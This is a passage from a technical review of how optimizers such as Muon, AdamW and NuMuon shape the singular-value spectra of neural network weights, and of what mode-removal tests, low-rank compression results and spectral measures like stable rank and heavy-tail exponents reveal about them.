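Shumaylov and colleagues plot the spectra of gradients and updates for a GPT-2 layer, but not of its weights, and the loss curves alone can't show whether Kaon's weight spectrum is as flat as Muon's. It could well be, because random factors average out over many steps. With the earlier learning rate of 0.02 and weight decay of 0.1, a steady direction reaches a singular value of 10 under Muon. If we multiply each step by an independent random number between 0 and 1, the singular value settles around 5, with fluctuations of only about 0.1. All steady directions would therefore end with nearly equal singular values,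 as they do under Muon.

Kaon is therefore good evidence against the idea that Muon works because each update is exactly flat, but it is not evidence about how flat the weights are.

### Similar scores with different spectra

Qu and colleagues tuned their two models to reach similar scores on CORE, a collection of language benchmarks, and the stable ranks still differed. The difference in spectra therefore can't simply come from one model being much better.

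The two models differed in the fine-tuning experiments, where each adapted best to a new text collection with the optimizer that had originally trained it. After full fine-tuning, the Muon-trained model's perplexity fell to 71.6 percent of its starting value with Muon and 73.9 percent with Adam. For the Adam-trained model, the figures were 71.9 percent with Muon and 71.0 percent with Adam. This doesn't prove that the models computed different functions before fine-tuning, since two networks with identical outputs can respond differently to training if their weights differ.

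Jha and Reagen (2026) report on more closely matched models, which have the same perplexity but different spectra. The spectra are of activations, the signals inside the network, not of weights. On rare tokens, the rank of the feed-forward activations grew as layer width to the power 0.44 under AdamW and 1.02 under Muon. Doubling the width would therefore multiply the rank by about 1.4 under AdamW and 2 under Muon.

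An activation spectrum depends on the inputs as well as the weights. If every input to a layer lies along one direction, the outputs do too, even if the weight matrix has a flat spectrum. So this result shows that models with equal perplexity can represent rare tokens differently, but not how their weight spectra compare.

### Rare facts

Wang and colleagues make a serious case that flatter weight spectra reflect something useful. They argue that Muon learns common and rare facts more evenly, and that a flatter spectrum is a sign of this.

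In Wang and colleagues' one-layer model, the gradient at the start of training has one singular value for each fact, roughly equal to how often the fact appears in the data. Plain gradient descent therefore strengthens a fact that makes up 10 percent of the data about a hundred times as fast as one that makes up 0.1 percent, while Muon strengthens both at the same rate. They prove that when the model trained with Muon has learned one fact almost perfectly, it has learned every other fact almost as well.

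SignGD, used as a stand-in for Adam, can learn the facts evenly, as Muon does, when the network represents each fact with its own coordinates. If the facts share coordinates, taking signs mixes them together, and the network can learn some facts much more slowly than others. In one such case, the smallest singular value of the first update was less than a quarter of the largest.

They then tested a real 160-million-parameter transformer on questions about more than 200,000 fictional people. A few people appeared very often in the training data and most appeared rarely. Whether trained with Muon, Adam or SGD, the transformer answered questions about the people who appeared often almost perfectly. On questions about those who appeared rarely, it did better with Adam than with SGD, and much better with Muon than with Adam.

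The kind of matrix also mattered. In separate runs on FineWeb, Wang and colleagues used Muon for only some of the matrices and Adam for the rest:

| Matrices trained with Muon | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| None | 3.924 |
| Query and key | 3.893 |
| Attention value and output | 3.764 |
| Attention value and output, and feed-forward | 3.586 |
| All of these | 3.565 |

Earlier research had found that the value, output and feed-forward matrices store facts. Using Muon for just these matrices gave 94 percent of the full improvement, while using it for just the query and key matrices gave 9 percent. The two gains overlap, so they needn't add up to 100 percent. Muon also flattens the spectra of the query and key matrices. If it did so in the run that used it for just those matrices, the flattening brought little benefit. Whether a flatter spectrum goes with a lower loss therefore seems to depend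 on what the matrix does.

The experiment with fictional people did not compare the models at the same overall loss. Muon learned faster in general, so part of its lead on rare people could come from being further along in training. The one-layer model is a better control because Muon kept the facts more balanced there at comparable loss. But Muon's flat updates caused both the balance and the flat weights in that model, so the result doesn't show that flattening the weights by some other means would help a network learn rare facts.

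### Other text and new tasks

The models of Liu, Wang and Zhang differed more on unfamiliar text than on the kind they were trained on. Before any fine-tuning, the validation losses were:

| Text | AdamW | Muon | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenWebText (the training source) | 3.010 | 2.974 | 0.036 |
| Instructions | 3.483 | 3.235 | 0.248 |
| Mathematics | 3.510 | 3.200 | 0.310 |
| Code | 3.264 | 3.000 | 0.264 |

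The gap was seven to nine times larger on the other texts. Two models that score nearly the same on their training objective can therefore compute clearly different functions on other texts. Muon also kept most or all of its advantage on distorted objects in the 3D networks of Stupariu and Manolache. In EGNN, for example, the gain was 5.2 percentage points on clean data and 4.4 on distorted data. The effective rank of the signals in EGNN's final layer was about twice as high under Muon.

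This advantage doesn't always last through further training. Liu, Wang and Zhang found that after fine-tuning on tasks such as mathematics, a model trained with Muon throughout could be no better than one trained with AdamW throughout. Based on an experiment with artificial text, they suggest that Muon makes models more likely to memorize examples, which can make it harder to learn a general pattern from little data. The memorization that helps with rare facts may therefore hurt performance on other tasks.

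The Moonlight models show how much the second optimizer matters. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned both versions with both optimizers and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

| Fine-tuning optimizer | Pretrained with AdamW | Pretrained with Muon |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 64.6 | 64.9 |
| Muon | 62.1 | 68.0 |

When fine-tuned with AdamW, the two models performed almost equally well. Pretraining with Muon helped only when fine-tuning also used Muon. If the flatter spectrum holds more transferable features, the fine-tuning optimizer also has to be able to use them.

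### What else differs between the runs

Learning rates for AdamW and Muon are not comparable unless the updates are rescaled. Without rescaling, AdamW moves the weights of a 768 by 768 matrix 6 to 11 times as far per step as Muon does at the same learning rate. Weights that move less stay closer to their random starting values, so they keep a flatter spectrum whatever the optimizer. Beneventano and colleagues used matched settings in their 124-million-parameter runs. If they did not rescale Muon's updates, its smaller steps could have inflated the difference between the two optimizers' spectra.

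Update size can't explain every result. Liu and colleagues scaled Muon's updates to AdamW's typical size for Moonlight and still found flatter spectra with Muon. Goyal and Ramkumar used a learning rate of 0.05 for Muon and 0.0018 for AdamW, so Muon's weights moved roughly 2.5 to 5 times as far per step, yet Muon's spectra were still flatter.

Weight decay can change both the size and the shape of a spectrum, but only over enough training steps. In the 124-million-parameter runs, the learning rate was at most 0.0006 and the weight decay was 0.01, so decay would have needed about 170,000 steps to take full effect. The runs lasted only 5,000 steps, so decay is an unlikely cause of the difference. Stupariu and Manolache tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each optimizer. That is fair for comparing accuracy, but the differences between their spectra may not come from the optimizer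 alone.

The learning rate schedule and the length of training also matter. Liu and colleagues compared the Moonlight models at 1.2 trillion tokens, before the learning rate had fallen to its lowest level. In Goyal and Ramkumar's model, the attention output matrices started at zero. Muon gave them a high rank almost immediately, while under AdamW their rank was still rising when training ended. AdamW's low rank in short runs may therefore be partly due to unfinished training, and a longer run could narrow the gap with Muon.

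Final loss is the hardest of these to control. Wang and colleagues' models differed by 0.36 in loss, so their spectra come from quite different stages of learning. Stopping the Muon run when it reaches AdamW's final loss would match the losses, but Muon would have trained on less data and might not have lowered its learning rate yet. Training AdamW for longer would instead give AdamW more data. A convincing comparison would need several runs of each optimizer that end at the same loss after a complete schedule, with updates of similar size. It would report the whole spectrum along with accuracy on common and rare facts.

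## Whether large singular values matter equally in differently trained models

Muon's flatter spectra make the largest modes stand out less in size, but a model can still depend heavily on them. The most detailed tests that remove modes from a trained network used models that predate Muon. The best evidence for Muon comes from compression tests, which remove many modes at once, and in these tests flatter weights did not reliably make a model more fragile.

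### The removal test

Removing mode i changes the output for an input x by σᵢ(vᵢᵀx) along uᵢ. Squaring this and averaging over inputs gives

harm to the output = σᵢ²cᵢ, where cᵢ is the average of (vᵢᵀx)².

The number cᵢ is the strength of the inputs along the mode's right singular vector. The harms from removing several modes of one matrix add up because the left singular vectors are perpendicular.

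Suppose a matrix has singular values 10 and 1, with input strengths 0.01 and 4 respectively. Removing the larger mode causes a harm of 100 × 0.01 = 1, and removing the smaller one causes a harm of 1 × 4 = 4. Dropping the smaller singular value therefore does four times as much harm as dropping the larger one.

Some changes also alter the spectrum without changing the harm. Suppose this matrix is diagonal and follows a normalization layer with learned gains. Multiplying the first gain by 10 and halving the second changes both input strengths to 1. Dividing the matrix's first column by 10 and doubling its second then keeps the network's outputs identical. The singular values change from 10 and 1 to 1 and 2, which reverses their order, but the harms are still 1 and 4.

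When a normalization layer directly follows W, doubling W quadruples each mode's harm without changing what the network computes, so only each mode's share of the total harm is meaningful. Here the shares are 20 and 80 percent.

Setting a mode to zero also removes any constant it contributes. If vᵢᵀx is 2 for every input, the formula gives a harm of 4σᵢ², although the mode only adds the same vector to every output. Replacing the component with its average would do no harm. Some studies use the average and others use zero.

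### From the output to the loss

A change in a layer's output affects the loss only as far as later layers respond to it. Suppose training has brought the average gradient to zero. Removing a mode with a small effect then raises the loss by about ½σᵢ²cᵢhᵢ, where hᵢ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards along uᵢ. (This assumes that the curvature is unrelated to the strength of the input.) With made-up curvatures of 8 and 0.5, the order in the example reverses again:

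| | Mode 1 | Mode 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value | 10 | 1 |
| Input strength | 0.01 | 4 |
| Harm to the output | 1 | 4 |
| Curvature of the loss | 8 | 0.5 |
| Harm to the loss | 4 | 1 |

A language model's output matrix scores the possible next words, and equally large changes to those scores can have very different effects on the prediction. Suppose "cup" and "glass" each have a 50% chance of coming next. Raising the score of "cup" by 0.5 and lowering the score of "glass" by 0.5 changes their probabilities to about 73% and 27%. Making the same change to the scores of two very unlikely words has almost no effect on the prediction.

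Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this on ten Pythia, Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters. Xu folded the final normalization layer's gains into the output matrix, so that shifting scale between the two could not affect the result. For each of 1,024 web documents, Xu then took the part of the final signal along the 5 percent of directions with the smallest singular values and replaced it with its average. For comparison, Xu made a change of the same length along random directions.

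The scores changed less than under the random changes, as expected from the small singular values. But in every model, the predicted probabilities and the loss changed several times as much on average. These directions account for a large share of the difference between the two leading candidates for the next word. When Xu compressed the output matrix by dropping its smallest singular values, the loss rose more than when he dropped random directions. The loss rose less when he dropped the directions with the least effect on the prediction.

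A random direction mixes large and small modes, so this comparison does not show that the smallest modes matter more than the largest. A tenth of the documents also accounted for most of the extra loss, and only 47 to 68 percent of documents, depending on the model, had predictions that changed more than they did under random changes.

### Removing a tenth of the spectrum at a time

In *Small Singular Values Matter*, Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) tested how removing singular values affects the language model Pythia-410M. They ranked the singular values of each matrix and split them into ten equal groups. They then set one group to zero in every matrix of one type, such as all the query matrices, and measured the rise in perplexity on a collection of books.

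| Matrices | Harm from removing each tenth |
|---|---|
| Query, key and value | Greatest for the largest values, then falling towards the smallest |
| Attention output | Small, except for a few of the largest values |
| Feed-forward | Greatest for the largest values, but greater for the smallest tenth than for the middle |

Singular values are a fair guide to the importance of each mode in the query, key and value matrices, but they understate the importance of the smallest modes in the feed-forward matrices.

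The matrices' shape may be part of the reason. The smallest singular values of a random square matrix are close to zero, so the corresponding modes barely affect the output even before training. In a random matrix four times as long as it is wide, the smallest singular value is about a third of the largest, so even the small modes affect the output noticeably. Staats and colleagues suggest that training can use these modes to weaken a direction relative to the others.

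They also compared the right singular vectors with the principal directions of each layer's inputs. In one feed-forward matrix of BERT, an older language model, the modes with the largest and smallest singular values had an overlap above 0.5 with an input direction. For a random vector of that length, the best overlap would be about 0.12. They treat such overlaps as a sign of learned features. But the overlap does not measure the input strength cᵢ, because a mode can line up exactly with an input direction that carries hardly any signal.

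In Pythia, the largest modes lined up with input directions within the first 1,000 updates, but the smallest modes of the feed-forward matrices did so only late in training. A model whose training ended early might therefore depend less on its smallest modes.

#### Before and after fine-tuning

Hsu and colleagues found in 2022 that small singular values were essential, but Sharma and colleagues found in 2023 that removing them could improve a model. Staats and colleagues attribute the disagreement to fine-tuning, which only Hsu's group did before removing singular values.

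To test this, they fine-tuned BERT on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. Accuracy stayed within the range of five normal runs when they removed the smallest tenth of the singular values before fine-tuning, but fell sharply when they removed the smallest tenth after fine-tuning. They conclude that the small singular values become important during fine-tuning.

Another possible explanation is that the small modes mattered all along, but the network could repair the damage when it was fine-tuned after the removal rather than before. Either way, the experiment shows that the harm from removing a mode depends on whether the network can train afterwards, which matters for compression methods that include a repair step.

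#### One architecture, two kinds of training

Staats and colleagues also come closest to addressing the question of differently trained models, in a small experiment with image classifiers. They trained the same network on CIFAR-10 in two ways, once normally and once in what researchers call the "lazy" way, with the network's final scores multiplied by 15. This multiplication meant that tiny changes to the weights could fit the data, so the matrices stayed close to their random starting values.

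Removing the smallest 20 percent of the singular values made almost no difference to the network trained in the ordinary way, but it significantly reduced the accuracy of the network trained in the lazy regime.

The size of the removed modes doesn't explain this. In a large random square matrix, the smallest 20 percent of singular values make up only about 0.7 percent of the sum of squares. If the inputs are equally strong in all directions, removing those modes changes the layer's output by the same 0.7 percent in mean square. Removing them probably harms the lazy network because it stores what it has learned in small differences, which the factor of 15 magnifies. In the formula for the loss, the curvature h is large.

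A second test supports the same conclusion. Staats and colleagues trained one network normally and another with its first two layers frozen at their random initial values. They then removed modes from those two layers until the sum of the singular values had fallen by 80 percent. The normal network's accuracy fell from 53.5 to 50 percent, while the partly frozen network's fell from 46 percent to the level of random guessing.

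In both tests the two networks also differed in accuracy before any modes were removed (53 versus 44 percent in the lazy experiment). They had learned different functions, so the result does not show that a mode's importance can change while the function stays the same. Neither test compared optimizers.

### Resizing modes instead of removing them

Removal is an extreme change, and a milder one tests whether the exact ratios between singular values matter. Luan, Xu and Xu (2026), in *Spectral Smoothing and Spiking Perturbations Reconfigure Capability Profiles and Selective Task Performance*, kept all the singular vectors and replaced each singular value with

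σᵢ^(1+α) · g^(−α), where g is the geometric mean of the singular values.

A negative α flattens the spectrum and a positive α concentrates it. With α = −0.15, for example, the singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 become 3.51, 1.95, 1.08 and 1.08. The paper applies this change to two of the feed-forward matrices in every layer of five Llama and Qwen models, without further training.

Flattening sometimes improved performance. At α = −0.15, Llama 3.1 8B's score on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K rose from 32.4 to 55.1 percent, while scores on a set of science questions hardly changed in any model. Strong concentration more reliably reduced performance on language and deduction tasks. The same proportional change to the spectrum had very different effects in different model families.

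Luan and colleagues chose the best of nine α values using the same questions on which they report the score. With 1,319 questions, this selection would normally add only a few points by luck, so it can't explain a gain of 23. But the prompt instructed the model to answer without reasoning steps, so part of the gain could come from the altered model writing them out anyway rather than from better arithmetic.

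### How compression ranks modes

Low-rank compression keeps only k modes of a matrix by storing it as the product of two thinner ones. For an n by n matrix, the two factors have 2nk entries in total, so saving 40 percent of the memory means keeping k = 0.3n modes and removing the other 70 percent.

*Optimizing Singular Spectrum for Large Language Model Compression* (2025) describes a method that learns an importance score for each mode from data and prunes by that score instead of by singular value.

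Other methods account for the layer's inputs before decomposing the matrix. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over a sample of inputs x, and let S be a matrix with SSᵀ = C. If W is replaced with W′, the mean squared change in the layer's output is the sum of the squared entries of (W − W′)S. By the Eckart–Young theorem, the best choice is therefore to decompose WS instead of W and drop the smallest singular values of WS. This step, called whitening, is the core of SVD-LLM.

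In the example with singular values 10 and 1, W is diagonal and S has diagonal entries 0.1 and 2. Their product WS has singular values 1 and 2. The squares of these values, 1 and 4, are the harms found in the removal test. A model compresses well under SVD-LLM if the spectrum of WS is concentrated. The stable rank of W does not account for S, so it can fail to reflect this concentration.

### Compressing models trained with AdamW and Muon

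Dolatabadi and colleagues trained three architectures with AdamW, Muon and NuMuon, then compressed all the trained models. Their largest model has 1.8 billion parameters, and they trained each version of it on about 42 billion tokens of educational web text. Besides SVD-LLM, they used ASVD, which adjusts for the typical size of each input coordinate but ignores correlations between coordinates, and Dobi-SVD, which optimizes its truncation on data.

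The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text at 40 percent compression, followed by its ratio to the uncompressed perplexity. The logarithm of this ratio is the increase in loss.

| 1.8 billion parameters | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 18.75 | 15.39 | 17.56 |
| SVD-LLM, whitening only | 51.68 (2.76) | 26.39 (1.71) | 19.18 (1.09) |
| Dobi-SVD | 28.83 (1.54) | 20.44 (1.33) | 18.63 (1.06) |
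| ASVD | 718.71 (38) | 1,443.55 (94) | 20.56 (1.17) |

Compression with SVD-LLM and Dobi-SVD damaged the Muon model less than the AdamW model. The same was true for the two smaller architectures, with 0.6 and 1.4 billion parameters, at this compression rate.

The paper's main table doesn't compare AdamW and Muon under the same conditions for SVD-LLM. Its figure for AdamW, 27.94, includes a repair step that trains a small LoRA correction after compression, while the figures for Muon and NuMuon in the same row are identical to their results without repair. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they substituted unrepaired results where the repair was unstable, which is probably why. Using 27.94 would give AdamW a ratio of only 1.49 and make Muon look more fragile than AdamW.

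In the two smaller architectures, Muon's figures with and without the repair differ, so both optimizers' models went through the repair. Perplexity still rose less with Muon than with AdamW, by a factor of 1.89 against 2.53 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 1.44 against 1.89 in the 1.4-billion-parameter model.

ASVD is the exception, because at 40 percent compression it damaged Muon-trained models more than AdamW-trained ones in all three architectures. At the largest size, however, neither model still worked. Both averaged 32.40 percent on seven benchmarks, where guessing would give about 29. At 20 percent compression, where both still worked, ASVD multiplied Muon's perplexity by 1.24 and AdamW's by 1.45.

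#### Benchmark scores give a less clear answer

The advantage for Muon is in perplexity, and benchmark scores do not consistently show it. These are the drops in the average benchmark score at 40 percent compression, in percentage points:

| Method and model size | AdamW | Muon | NuMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM, 0.6 billion | 10.5 | 12.1 | 7.6 |
| SVD-LLM, 1.4 billion | 10.6 | 9.7 | 2.0 |
| SVD-LLM, 1.8 billion | 14.9 | 15.9 | 3.9 |
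| Dobi-SVD, 0.6 billion | −0.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Dobi-SVD, 1.4 billion | 7.5 | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Dobi-SVD, 1.8 billion | 6.6 | 10.1 | 3.4 |

Muon lost more points than AdamW in four of the six cases. Some of this may be because its models started with higher scores and so had more points to lose. Different measures of harm therefore lead to different conclusions about whether Muon's models depend more on the removed modes than AdamW's do. Only NuMuon's advantage over Muon holds in every row.

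### What stable rank predicts

The weights of the Muon models had a somewhat higher stable rank than those of the AdamW models, at least in the feed-forward matrices of the smallest architecture. If stable rank predicted how much a model depends on its smaller modes, compression should have hurt the Muon models more. It hurt them less under two of the three methods, as measured by perplexity, and the order varied when measured by benchmark score. So a difference in stable rank between an AdamW model and a Muon model does not reliably predict which one can lose more modes without performing much worse.

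Within the Muon family, the link is much stronger. Muon's polar factor is the update that lowers the loss fastest, to first order, among all updates with a spectral norm of at most 1. NuMuon also requires the singular values of the update to sum to at most k. The best update under both limits gives the k strongest directions of the momentum the maximum singular value of 1, so NuMuon keeps only those directions.

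Weight decay extends this limit from the updates to the weights. With weight decay λ and no extra scaling of the updates, the sum of W's singular values has a long-run upper bound of k/λ, by the same argument that limits the largest singular value under Muon to 1/λ. Muon's corresponding bound on the sum is n/λ for an n by n matrix. W can still have rank above k, because different steps can keep different directions. In practice, NuMuon's strongest update directions stayed closer than Muon's to the strongest directions of the weights, so NuMuon kept adding to modes that were already large.

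In the main experiments, NuMuon started by using all the directions and ended by using a quarter of them. Its weights had a lower stable rank than Muon's in every layer, and compression harmed its models much less. Before compression, however, its perplexity in the largest model was worse than Muon's (17.56 compared with 15.39).

Dolatabadi and colleagues then varied the share of directions in the 0.6-billion-parameter model and compressed each version by 80 percent with Dobi-SVD:

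| Optimizer and share of directions in each update | Uncompressed perplexity | Compressed perplexity | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| NuMuon, 5% | 29.13 | 31.93 | 1.10 |
| NuMuon, 25% | 21.85 | 44.69 | 2.05 |
| NuMuon, 50% | 20.27 | 46.66 | 2.30 |
| NuMuon, 80% | 19.31 | 43.70 | 2.26 |
| Muon, 100% | 19.20 | 50.31 | 2.62 |
| AdamW | 25.39 | 115.94 | 4.57 |

A tighter budget gave a lower stable rank and, with one small exception, less damage. AdamW doesn't fit this pattern, because it had by far the largest ratio even though its feed-forward matrices had a lower stable rank than Muon's. Within the family, the schedule mattered as well as the share of directions. Two schedules that began with all the directions and ended at 25 percent did better than a constant 25 percent, both before compression and in the ratio.

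Stable rank may not be the cause even among the NuMuon models. A gradient is a sum of terms δxᵀ, so its strongest directions tend to be those with strong inputs. NuMuon keeps only these directions, so it probably concentrates the spectrum of WS as well as that of W, and the spectrum of WS determines the harm to the output. Measuring both spectra in the same models would show which one better predicts the harm.

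### Limits of the compression evidence

The AdamW and Muon models differed in more than their optimizer. AdamW used a peak learning rate of 0.0003 that fell along a cosine curve, and its settings list no weight decay. Muon and NuMuon used a learning rate of 0.01 that stayed constant until the last fifth of training, with a weight decay of 0.1. Weight decay and the learning rate schedule can both change the spectrum, so differences between the AdamW models and the others may not come from the optimizer alone. Differences between Muon and NuMuon are easier to attribute to the optimizer because they shared these settings.

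Compression results also provide little evidence about individual modes. Two modes can be redundant, so that removing either is harmless but removing both is not. The increases in loss from removing individual modes need not add up, even though the harms to a single layer's output do. And because these methods compress every layer, each layer after the first receives inputs already altered by damage to earlier layers.

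Finally, the compression methods are designed to limit the damage, so how much a model appears to depend on the removed modes is partly a result of how well the method selects them. For the 1.8-billion-parameter Muon model, the perplexity ratio at 40 percent compression ranges from 1.33 to 94, depending only on the method.

### The missing direct comparison

No published study appears to have removed modes, one at a time or a tenth at a time, from both an AdamW model and a Muon model with the same architecture, data and loss. No one seems to have repeated the test by Staats and colleagues on a model trained with Muon either.

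The closest experiments filter the updates during training instead of the finished weights. Goyal and Ramkumar flattened only some of the momentum's singular values, and Magakyan and colleagues kept only the strongest directions of each update. A network trained without certain update directions can learn to do without them, so its final loss does not measure how much a normally trained network depends on the corresponding modes. Magakyan and colleagues also report that their loss curves ran parallel after an initial phase. The gap between the full and filtered versions may therefore come mostly from faster learning early on.

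One could test this directly by taking two models trained with different optimizers to nearly equal loss and removing the same tenth of the spectrum from one type of matrix at a time, with no repair afterwards. For each tenth, one would record the singular values σ, the input strengths c and the rise in loss on the same held-out text. If σ²c predicted the rise equally well in both models but σ² alone did not, the optimizers would differ mainly in how they divide a mode's effect between the weights and the inputs. If tenths with equal σ²c raised the loss by different amounts, the cause would be how the later layers use the output.

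## Which spectral measurements can be compared across models

Removal tests need data and many evaluations, so researchers often compare models by a single number computed from the weights. Several of these numbers can show that two spectra differ in shape, but only removal tests measure how much a model depends on its modes. Raw singular values can differ a hundredfold between networks with identical outputs.

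### How much the measures vary at equal accuracy

*Position* (Zhang and Louis, 2025) tested measures that researchers compute from trained weights to predict performance on new data. The study trained three image classifiers (Network-in-Network, ResNet-50 and DenseNet-121) on CIFAR-10 and on FashionMNIST, a set of small clothing pictures. It used Adam and SGD with momentum, seven learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1, two stopping rules and eight seeds per setting.

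They then paired runs with the same architecture and data whose test errors differed by at most one percentage point. For each measure, they computed the difference between the logarithms of its values in the two runs, and took the median over pairs. The exponential of that median is the typical factor by which the measure differs between similarly accurate networks.

| Measure | Median log difference | Typical factor |
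|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0 | 1 |
| Ratio of Frobenius to spectral norms | 0.135 | 1.14 |
| Sum of the layers' spectral norms | 0.857 | 2.4 |
| Norm of all the weights | 0.895 | 2.4 |
| Distance from the starting weights, in spectral norm | 1.371 | 3.9 |
| Product of the layers' spectral norms | 65.5 | 10²⁸ |

The product varies so much because differences multiply across layers. Doubling the spectral norm of 50 layers raises the product by a factor of about 10¹⁵. The ratio in the second row, which is closely related to stable rank, varied least among the spectral measures because the common scale cancels. Its typical factor ranged from 1.07 to 1.38 across the six combinations of architecture and data. But Zhang and Louis point out that a stable measure can still be useless. Their example is the number of parameters, which never changes within an architecture and so can't distinguish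 a good run from a bad one.

They also plotted the measures against the amount of training data. For DenseNet-121 on FashionMNIST, trained with Adam at a learning rate of 0.001, the distance from the starting weights fell and then rose sharply, crossing the curve for the ratio of norms. At 0.01, neither measure changed direction, but their order was reversed. For ResNet-50 on the same dataset at 0.01, the spectral measures dipped and then rose under Adam but declined steadily under SGD. The accuracy curves overlapped in both comparisons.

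The crossing means little, because a distance and a ratio have different units. The change of direction is more serious, because the measure falls with more data in the SGD runs but eventually rises in the Adam runs, so someone who saw only one set of runs could draw the wrong conclusion about the other.

Models with the same outputs can have singular values of very different raw size. Zhang and Louis proved that, in a scale-invariant network, SGD with a fixed learning rate and weight decay gives the same outputs at every step as a second run in which the learning rate grows exponentially and the weight decay changes to match. The weights in the second run grow exponentially relative to those in the first. If this relative growth is 0.01 percent per step, every singular value is 148 times as large after 50,000 steps.

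Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should change when the optimizer changes what a network learns, but they argue that it shouldn't change when the predictions stay the same. The proof shows that measures of size can do so. The comparison at equal test error is weaker evidence, because two networks with the same error can classify different images correctly. Some of the variation in the ratio of norms may reflect real differences between the learned functions.

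### Effective rank and compression

Removal tests give some direct support for effective rank. Andriianov and colleagues trained a language model with their nuclear-norm penalty, then truncated its weight matrices to different numbers of modes. The model kept its quality when the number of modes matched the effective rank computed from plain singular values, but degraded sharply with fewer. Stable rank did not provide a similar threshold because it depends too heavily on the largest singular value.

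They also compared two models with 500 million parameters, one trained with their penalty and one with ordinary weight decay. When compression was limited to keep validation loss no more than 4 percent above that of the best uncompressed model, the penalized model shrank by a factor of 1.89 and the ordinary one by 1.14. The model with the lower effective rank therefore depended less on its small modes.

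The rule has limits even in these models. Cutting the embeddings and the output matrix to their effective ranks sharply reduced quality, so Andriianov and colleagues left those matrices whole. Their penalty is also designed to shrink small modes during training, so the network has time to adapt to their loss. A low effective rank that arises another way, such as from a change of optimizer, may not mean the same thing. In Dolatabadi's compression tests, stable rank failed to predict whether AdamW or Muon models would degrade more, which is a reason for caution.

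### Heavy-tail exponents

A heavy-tail exponent describes how quickly the large singular values thin out. Researchers square the singular values, choose a cut-off, and fit a curve to the density of the squared values λ above it:

density ∝ λ^(−α).

A smaller α means a heavier tail. Pang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *HTMuon*, derive what the exponent implies for the singular values themselves. If the kth largest equals the largest times k^(−s), then α = 1 + 1/(2s). For a matrix with 1,000 singular values that follow this rule exactly:

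| α | s | 100th singular value, relative to the largest | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 0.10 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 0.32 | 62 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0.46 | 149 |

Multiplying the matrix by a constant leaves α unchanged, so the exponent measures shape alone.

#### The case for the exponent

In *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning*, Martin (2026) argues from fits to thousands of layers in hundreds of models that well-trained layers tend towards α = 2. At this value, each tenfold range of λ contributes equally to the sum of squared singular values, so values of λ between 1 and 10 add as much as those between 10 and 100. When α is below 2, the few largest values dominate the sum, which Martin associates with overfitting. When α is above 2, the tail may be too weak. He describes the special role of α = 2 as an empirical claim supported by theoretical arguments.

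Pang and colleagues tested the idea on Muon. They argue that its flat updates keep heavy tails from forming in the weights and thereby limit the model's quality. Their optimizer, HTMuon, makes the same kind of update as Dong and Sawin's Muon^p, with a power of 0.125, so that singular values of 5 and 0.1 in the momentum become 1.22 and 0.75. Under HTMuon, the fitted exponents of the weights were lower than under Muon in most layers, and perplexity on web text was lower at every size:

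| LLaMA model | AdamW | Muon | HTMuon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 million parameters | 31.85 | 28.80 | 27.88 |
| 135 million | 23.33 | 22.23 | 21.25 |
| 350 million | 16.96 | 16.81 | 16.79 |
| 1 billion (HTMuon on every fifth step) | 15.11 | 14.33 | 14.17 |

COSMOS, another variant of Muon, also had lower exponents than Muon and slightly lower perplexity in the two smallest models. Another experiment replaced the singular values of every update with a fixed power-law sequence, regardless of the momentum's singular values. This also lowered the exponents and performed better than Muon but worse than HTMuon.

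These results favour the exponent as a guide within the Muon family. They don't show that the heavier tails caused the improvement, because HTMuon changes every training step and also left the weights with smaller norms. Its advantage over Muon was only 0.02 at 350 million parameters. The comparisons of exponents also cover only Muon and its variants, so they don't show whether the exponent correctly ranks a Muon model against an AdamW one. AdamW's perplexity was worse than Muon's at every size, but other groups have found more concentrated spectra under AdamW. If AdamW's exponents are also lower, the exponent would wrongly rank AdamW above Muon.

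#### The case against

Ranking models by their power-law exponents can give the wrong order when their architectures differ. *When Does Removing LayerNorm Help?* (2026) compares language models that use layer normalization with models that squash each signal into a fixed range. In one pair, trained on 118 million tokens, 92.2 percent of the layers in the model without normalization had exponents below 6, the paper's limit for a power-law spectrum, compared with 63.6 percent in the normalized model. Yet the model without normalization had a 27.9 percent higher validation loss.

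The limit varies between papers. *Predicting Privacy Leakage from Weight Spectral Density* (2026) gives 2 to 4 as the range for well-trained layers and treats anything above 4 as nearly random. A layer with α = 5 is therefore undertrained by this standard, though the other paper would count it as healthy. The fit also depends on the cut-off, since a higher cut-off leaves less of the spectrum in the fit. The usual procedure picks the cut-off that gives the best fit, so the exponents of two models may describe different fractions of their singular values.

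#### Pooling models of different depths

An older study, *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (Martin and Mahoney, 2021), shows that a measure can work within groups of similar models and fail across groups. Martin and Mahoney analysed about 150 image classifiers. Models in each group had the same depth but differed in batch size, weight decay and other training settings. The study distinguished scale measures, such as the spectral norm, from shape measures, such as the exponent.

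Within each group, the average exponent fell as test accuracy rose, as their theory predicts, though the strength of the relationship varied. But when they pooled the 54 models of several depths trained on photographs of house numbers, the exponent rose with accuracy. The spectral norm rose with accuracy at fixed depth but fell with accuracy in the pooled data. The other 96 models showed no such reversal.

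Some made-up numbers show how this can happen:

| | Exponent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shallow model A | 3.0 | 80% |
| Shallow model B | 2.8 | 82% |
| Deep model A | 3.6 | 90% |
| Deep model B | 3.4 | 92% |

At each depth, the model with the lower exponent is more accurate. Across all four models, though, accuracy and the exponent are positively correlated, because greater depth raises both.

Martin and Mahoney found that a combined measure, which multiplies each layer's exponent α by the logarithm of its largest λ, removed the reversal. However, this measure depends on the size of the weights. Doubling a scale-invariant matrix with α = 3 adds 1.8 to its term (using base-10 logarithms) without changing the network's outputs. The combined measure is therefore a poor choice for comparing models trained with different learning rates or weight decay.

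### Outliers above a random baseline

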